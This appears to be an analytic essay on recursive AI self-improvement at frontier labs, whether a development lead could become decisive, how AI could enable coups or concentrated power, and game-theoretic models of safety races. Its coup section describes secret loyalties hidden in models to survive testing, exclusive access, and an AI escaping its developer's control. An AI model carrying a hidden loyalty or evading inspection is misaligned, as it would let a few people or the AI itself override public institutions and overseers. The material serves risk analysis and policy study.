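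Revenue can give A that extra speed, because a better model earns money that buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic loop is already running at AI companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 30-fold in little over a year, from $376 million to $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But money can't always buy chips quickly. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for short-term computing capacity (InterCapital gave a much lower figure), and it warns in its prospectus that it may need more. Rivals such as Google can also buy chips with money from other businesses, so the company with the most AI revenue won't necessarily have the most computing power.

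A lab can also extend its lead by keeping its best models in-house. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Rivals can't use an unreleased model for their own research, and they can't distil it because they never see its outputs.

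A company that keeps a model secret earns nothing directly from it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. He presumably meant its lead in the market, since researchers inside the company could have gone on using the model.

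Ideas are harder to lock up than models. Staff change jobs, and a new training method may take a sentence to explain. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic evidently worries about this too. It removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of its research, because, as co-founder Sam McCandlish put it, publication "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him.)

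Experiments also take computing power and calendar time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An AI that produced ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Suppose a new model takes six months, three for research and three for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI made the research ten times faster, the cycle would fall to 3.3 months, and even instant research would only cut it to three.

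A limit like this keeps the gap between A and B small if both face it equally. But if A has far more chips, the shortage helps A, because B can't make up the difference by copying A's ideas.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of what outsiders know about AI doing AI research comes from the developers. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reported in its updated listing prospectus of November 2 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures are self-reported, though a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Their relevance to research is less clear, since code can be longer without being more useful.

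A second July note from METR (2026) estimates how much faster researchers work when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. For 45 times as much code, the same formula gives 6.7.

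The measured rise in Anthropic's pace is much smaller. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered that very weak evidence.

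This is the best available measurement, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate may also overstate improvement on other tasks, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check. And the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

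Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Anthropic's scores jumped in the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company might have been catching up with its rivals or made an unusually large increase in training compute.

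In later work, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which weakens the second explanation. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Catching up is harder to dismiss, because a company that catches up by copying the leaders also improves faster than before, and METR examined only one company.

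Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and in August the company said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that they had crossed it by mid-July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but based this on models it expected to build rather than existing ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

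There is less evidence about OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. This shows how much its staff use AI, but not how much they discover with it. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

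Results from an outside test of that second question were less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six AI models on a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Starting from a record set in March 2026, and with up to $10,000 each to spend, the models added only small improvements. They might have looked better from an easier starting point, but frontier AI research is probably more like the late stage of this contest.

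Critics also see a sales pitch in the talk of self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote, "The big AI companies are all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Anthropic had filed for its listing just before it published its warning in June. But METR's view counts against the idea that the whole story is marketing. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, and it thought Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

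### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't mean the loop has passed the critical point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would pass that point if each additional point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9% per index point since coding agents appeared. At 14 index points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in productivity over the year, and a 15% gain to a sevenfold rise.

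On these numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain produces a further 0.6 of a gain, which produces 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If staff and computing power kept growing at steady rates, progress would eventually level off at 2.5 times the pace it would have without feedback. METR's twofold speed-up therefore fits a loop that falls well short of sustaining itself, though it also fits the early part of a runaway.

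METR's July note calls the estimate's calibration "very loose", and the authors think the 9% has been rising. They did the calculation before METR published its findings on Anthropic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another reason for caution. It derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while the number stays below 1.

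METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. The blogger TheZvi, reviewing the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more alarmed and says simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That assumes b keeps rising. If AI runs out of easy improvements first, the same data will turn out to have shown the start of a temporary acceleration.

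Developers may race to automate AI research long before anyone knows whether doing so would give them a decisive lead. TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes this will see a few months' delay as a threat to its survival, even if the loop later proves too weak to sustain itself.

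### What an uncatchable lead would look like

A lead of a few months would become uncatchable only if it grew in months as well as in index points. To check this, one could record when the leader and the next developer each first reached successive levels of capability. The follower would be losing ground if its delay grew from three months at one level to five at the next and eight at the one after, but keeping up if the delay stayed at three months, however large the gap in scores became.

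Those dates would have to include unreleased models. TheZvi points out that Anthropic's released models alone could look like a steady trend with one jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models included. Outsiders who compare released products could therefore miss a lead growing inside a company, or think a company had lost its lead when it had only delayed a release.

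A second sign would be progress that kept speeding up across several generations of models while the leader's staff and computing power stayed level. So far, Anthropic's computing power has kept growing. Faster growth in training compute may not explain the acceleration, but the acceleration still might not continue without more chips.

The gain would also have to reach beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. A developer could become very good at speeding up training code and still be only slightly ahead in medicine, engineering or weapons design. A lead limited to AI research might give it better models later, but little power over anyone in the meantime.

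Finally, rivals would have to lose the ability to copy the leader. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by only about four months. In November 2026, just after METR had reported Anthropic's doubled pace, Google said its Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. If the best methods stayed secret and the leader held most of the chips, the lag would stretch toward a year and then keep growing. If it eventually stopped growing, the follower would still reach the same capabilities later, unless the leader used the time to stop it.

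## What power a winner would hold, and what could check it

A developer that is three months ahead has three months to gain an advantage that its rivals can't undo by catching up. The largest would be what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination also takes more than the power to destroy, since a state with a hundred nuclear missiles can ruin its enemies without being able to govern them.

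Dominating the AI market would be much easier than gaining the power to disempower every opponent. A company with 90% of all AI sales would still pay taxes, obey court orders and rely on governments to protect its property. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, says that much thinking about AI policy nevertheless assumes a large enough lead would let its holder disempower every opponent.

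The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a far longer lead than any in AI so far, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, so perhaps it couldn't have, but it also didn't try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how an American-backed plan for international control collapsed when Stalin realised that the West could easily outvote him.

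According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom thinks that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage wouldn't stop an AI. One is a dislike of large gambles. Suppose a state with a quarter of the world's resources could launch an attack that was equally likely to win it everything or lose it everything. On average the attack would double its holdings, yet most governments would refuse. An AI that cared only about its average gain would attack. This difference matters if the AI makes the decision, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner of a race might lose control of its AI, which could then dominate the world.

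### From a better model to power over people

Money is the most familiar route to power. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is a little over 1% of the roughly $5 trillion the US federal government collects. To overtake the government's revenue, Anthropic's would have to triple four years in a row, and its customers would need to have more than $5 trillion a year to spend on its products.

A developer has more leverage when its customers have no substitute for its model. The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems in 2026 after a dispute over their use. That would have been much harder if no other company sold a comparable model. But the Pentagon has remained interested in Claude Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

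A lead in hacking could turn into power sooner than a lead in weapons design, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. The advantage can also disappear quickly, since defenders with the same model can look for the same flaws and fix them. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners so they could secure critical software.

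Wealth can also buy influence over the law. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a dominant firm can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, and that this influence then helps the firm stay dominant. An AI developer could also gain influence through how its models answer millions of people's questions about politics. Political influence could weaken the agencies that are supposed to restrain the company, but it wouldn't give the company military power.

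### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI able to do their work would remove this check. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

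If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, leaving ten people, that chance rises to about 74%.

A coup also requires a much smaller lead than world domination, because the plotters only have to overcome one country's institutions, perhaps for a few days, and don't have to defeat a foreign army. A three-month advantage might be enough.

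Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

- Institutions may replace staff with AI that is loyal to their leaders personally.
- Someone may build secret loyalties into AI that inspectors can't easily detect.
- A few people may gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons development.

Training an AI model to be personally loyal to its commander is dangerous because nearly every copy would then obey the commander's illegal orders, whereas 100 soldiers would each decide for themselves. Nearly every copy would refuse such orders if developers had trained the model to do so and the training worked. This could decide a coup only if armed forces had already handed AI a large part of their work. Rendall and colleagues describe the automation of warfare as a trend that a race would accelerate.

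A secret loyalty might need to reach only a small part of the armed forces. According to the paper, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units failed to intervene. But the loyalty would have to survive testing and retraining, and the plotters would have to hide it from colleagues working on the same model. Automated research makes hiding it easier, since fewer people help build each new model. A compromised model could also pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build.

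Exclusive access is the closest of the three to current practice. Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 while everyone else had only weaker models. But for a few plotters to have exclusive access, someone would have to restrict it inside the company too, and colleagues might notice.

No government has yet handed an army or a ministry over to AI, so all of this concerns a future in which one does. Plotters who used such an AI to seize power would also be in danger themselves, because they would have removed the people who could have stopped them, and few would be left to stop the AI if it pursued different aims.

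### When a company defies its government, or outgrows it

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order included no details of the security concern behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

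A partner had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and to work with officials on security for future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions (The AZB, 2026, *Anthropic Export Controls*).

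In mid-2026 the government could still shut down a leading developer's best products with one letter. A company that wanted to escape this control would do better to hide its strongest model than to defy an order, since officials can't restrict a model they don't know about. But the company would still need people, buildings and electricity, all within the government's reach.

The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not whether it could have access. The Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of military work. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

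The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, and blocked both President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

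The judges disagreed about whether a company's restrictions on its own model make the company a threat. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company that could do this secretly would hold a veto over the military that no voter had given it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction is more useful for the coup argument, because an army that knows what a model will refuse to do can buy a different one, but it can't plan around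 a secret loyalty.

A model that refuses an illegal order can also provide some of the check on power that a soldier's refusal does. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. If they are right, developers will drop limits that might one day obstruct an illegal order. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, though, so the dispute is weak evidence that anyone in government wants AI for a coup.

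### When a government controls the companies

A government can control who uses a model without owning the company that made it. For about a week in June, Anthropic could supply Mythos only to organisations the government had approved. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

Officials had security reasons for both decisions, but they were still choosing who would have abilities that others lacked, a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors worry about. Nationalisation would go much further. It would stop a company from becoming more powerful than the state, but it would also remove the company's ability to refuse government demands, and could put the most capable AI under the same leader as the army and the police.

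### What could stop a winner

Rival developers limit a company's power because customers can switch to them, but they don't limit a government's power in the same way. A government that can buy from several developers can drop one that refuses its terms, so competition can leave a cautious developer with less power to refuse. Rivals are also a weaker check if progress is very fast, because a three-month lag is then a much larger gap in capability.

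The winner would also depend on its suppliers. Akimitsu argues that whoever controls an input nobody else can provide has leverage over everything made from it. An American developer needs processors from Taiwan, which are made with Dutch machines, and gallium, which comes almost entirely from China. American antitrust law can't reach those suppliers, but foreign governments can stop them from exporting. An embargo would slow the developer's growth, but the chips it already had would keep running. If better algorithms made those chips ten times as productive, the developer could go on gaining for some time. Cutting off a data centre's electricity would work at once, but only someone who controlled the territory could do it.

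Courts are slow. Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic on March 3, and the appeals court ruled on September 25, nearly seven months later. If AI capability doubles every six months, it slightly more than doubles in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows about a hundredfold, and the judges rule on a situation that no longer exists. Regulators who need months to write a rule have the same problem. Nationalisation can be faster, but only if officials know what a company has built.

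Nuclear deterrence is much harder to overcome. If a country can launch 200 warheads and its enemy can stop each one with 99% reliability, there is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the enemy would need about 99.95% reliability against each. These figures assume that the warheads fail independently, but a cyberattack on the command system could disable many at once, which is one reason AI worries nuclear strategists. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of such an attack could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. Some strategists want states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it becomes capable of such an attack.

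Physical production takes time too. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have no effect until they get through procurement and production. An AI could design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build and deploy thousands of them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also cited by Rendall and colleagues, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If that progress sped up factories as well as research, production delays would be a weaker check.

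Nuclear weapons and the slow pace of manufacturing are the checks most likely to survive a short burst of progress in software, but they mainly protect countries from one another. A president or general who used AI to seize power at home wouldn't face nuclear retaliation and might need few new weapons. Institutions such as courts, legislatures and regulators would have to stop such a coup, and they are the checks that fast progress weakens most.

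### More developers or fewer

One response to concentrated power is to keep more developers in the contest, but Bostrom and others worry that this would also make them race harder. In the patent race described earlier, increasing the number of firms from two to four raised total spending from 50 to 75. Rivals in AI might also skip safety work to save time. Bostrom favoured collaboration between projects partly for this reason. But if the leading developers merged, fewer outsiders would be able to restrain whoever controlled the combined project.

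The following made-up numbers show the conflict. They treat an accident caused by haste and an abuse of power as independent dangers:

| Number of developers | Chance of an accident | Chance of an abuse of power | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 22% |

Two developers are the safest choice here. But if a sole developer had only a 10% chance of abusing its power, the combined danger with one developer would fall to 14.5%, and a monopoly would be safest. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so people who take both dangers seriously can still disagree about whether governments should merge the leading developers or break them up.

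The conflict is less severe if control doesn't follow from ownership. A legislature, courts and several agencies could share oversight of a single project, so that no one person could give its models unrestricted orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several parties have access to the strongest capabilities and that developers train models to refuse to help with coups. Alternatively, several developers could keep competing under a common limit on how much safety work they could skip.

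Shared oversight works only if it holds when a powerful person wants an exception. The former officials accuse the Pentagon of deciding to blacklist Anthropic first and finding reasons afterwards, citing the fact that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he signed the formal determination. Anthropic could at least sue, and it had revenue from other customers in the meantime. If a president told the managers of a single national project to remove a safeguard, they could not sue and would have no other customers to support them.

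## How the pressure to finish first lowers safety

The made-up table above assumed that accidents become more likely as more developers compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) derives a similar result from the teams' incentives. It reduces the race to a single decision about how much safety each team gives up for speed when its rivals face the same choice.

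### One choice between speed and safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

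Each team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that earns nothing when a competitor wins has e = 1 even if it doesn't dislike the competitor. This is the winner-take-all case, while a 60/40 split of the prize corresponds to an e of one third.

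The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, since full precautions always set a team back one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely decides the race. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

### How much safety survives

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought this assumption was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

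If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Now let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team seldom wins, so it gives up little by making its AI more dangerous. The same balancing of gain and loss, done separately for each capability, gives

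s = c/(1 + e(n − 1))

again with a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and could then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

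s = Δ/e

A leader that is 0.2 ahead when e = 1 can afford a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. These are the average risks over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
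| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The top row is easy to check. With no information, each team chooses a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75. With private information, the stronger of two teams has a capability of 1 on average and chooses a safety level of half that, which gives a 50% risk. With public information, the average gap between the teams is 0.5, which would also give a 50% risk, but a gap of more than 1 brings no extra safety, so the risk is slightly higher.

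In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams give up safety without improving their positions. With two teams, e = 1 and private information, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, has to consider that it might be strong, with a good chance of winning and therefore something to lose. With private information, a weak team knows it is weak and takes more risk. Strong teams don't become more careful to compensate. In the top row, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the same level every team chose when it knew nothing.

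Making capabilities public raises the risk when teams are close. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, and e = 1. If neither knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If both know, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, the gap between them, and its risk rises to 90%. For teams at 1.0 and 0.1, making capabilities public lowers the leader's risk from 50% to 10%, because the other team is too far behind to catch up.

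Lowering enmity (e) between teams improves safety more when capabilities are public. With two teams, a leader takes full precautions once its lead reaches e, while a team with private information does so once its capability reaches 1 + e. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the lead required in the public case, but lowers the capability required in the private case only from 2 to 1.5. A weak team that expects to lose still risks little by cutting precautions, even if it doesn't much mind losing. This is why public information is slightly riskier than private information at e = 1 and slightly safer at e = 0.5.

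When skill matters more, private information is safer than public information, as the bottom row of the table shows. With private information, the danger comes from a weak winner, which is possible only if every team is weak. With public information, it comes from a close race, which only requires the best two teams to be near each other in skill. Extra teams can therefore make a race with private information safer, because they make it less likely that every team is weak. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In the other two information cases, more teams always raise the risk until it reaches its limit.

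Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, though they add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The harm here comes from teams knowing how capable their rivals are. Knowing what precautions rivals take is different, and an agreement to slow down would require it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, simultaneously with the others, and learns nothing about its rivals during the race. Where rivals can watch each other and respond, restraint can be an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The model also assumes that safety can only hurt a team's competitive position, so a safer AI never sells better. With two teams, no information and e = 1, the risk falls from 25% at µ = 1.5 to zero at µ = 2. Nobody can measure µ or e for the real industry, so these percentages are useful for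 comparing situations but worthless as forecasts.

The best score also wins for certain, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed that. In their version two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

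Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays a smaller part, because the same cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Public information about each state's strength is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. When luck plays a large part, two evenly matched states that know each other's strength gain little from a tiny advantage and restore their precautions quickly, while states that know only their own strength adjust more slowly.

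In the paper's main worked example, publicity becomes riskier than secrecy above m = 6. Even then, the added risk can't be large, because Armstrong et al.'s formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases for the same enmity and weight of skill once luck plays no part. The case for secrecy therefore looks rather weak.

Being ahead doesn't seem to matter very much in the commercial AI race, since OpenAI has usually led on benchmarks and Anthropic still overtook it in sales. It might matter much more in a race to automate AI research, if developers came to believe that a lead of a few weeks would grow by itself.

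Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. This fits the prediction that a state which thinks it is behind will rush, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, and a missile count doesn't measure how much safety anyone gave up. The first atomic bomb is a more relevant example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them were still worried when the government went ahead with the test.

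In another version of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is total and neither state knows its own strength, a state that was already cutting corners cuts its precautions by a further half. Its caution still lowers its chance of winning by as much as before, but it now controls only half of the danger. This version seems closer to AI development, where every developer trains and tests powerful models long before anyone could claim to have won.

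*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wider gap between competitors lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

### More firms, and more money for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

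They also find a critical market size above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss for a firm, yet firms still race. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, while losing to a rival under the same risk has an expected value of −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects its rivals to go ahead will still try to beat them.

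Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on computing power or investment could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation, regulation of resources, devices that let firms commit themselves, and a cautious public developer as policies that can improve welfare in some environments. Policymakers would have to weigh consolidation against the danger of leaving one firm with too much power.

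### When safety pays

Critics of the race argument reply that unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits. The first section's example included this as a cost of 5 for skipping a test, but didn't explain where the cost would come from. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains this for a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses.

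Think of travel agencies that run a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can reduce such accidents by paying for safety training, and its cost of serving a customer is

a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of safety-training data, b the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, β how quickly the model learns from the data, and a everything else.

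In this model, competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Part of what an agency gains from a better chatbot is business taken from other agencies, which adds nothing to the total. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, each has about 1.9 times the amount of safety data that would maximise combined profit.

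That comparison uses a low benchmark, though. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces each one's safety data by about 20%, because each sells less and has less to protect. The developer, by contrast, has more reason to do its own safety training as the number of agencies grows, because that training serves all of them at once.

The developer may still do too little. An improvement that costs 30 and saves five agencies 10 each is worth making, because the total savings are 50. But a developer that can recover only half of those savings through higher fees gets 25, so it doesn't make the improvement. Fines help by raising b, the cost of an accident. If the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of training data (β = 1), doubling b leads agencies that do their own safety training to use 41% more data, which lowers their accident rate by 29%.

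Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to them. Customers can notice bad advice and go elsewhere, but they get no such warning before a one-time disaster, and most of its victims may never have been customers. Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what a company owns, since a company worth $1 trillion can pay for at most a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster. The main model also has only one developer, so it doesn't include a race. The reply is convincing for everyday failures, where safety work makes the product better, but much less so for precautions against dangers that buyers can't see.

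### People in a simulated race

None of these models shows how people behave when they race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

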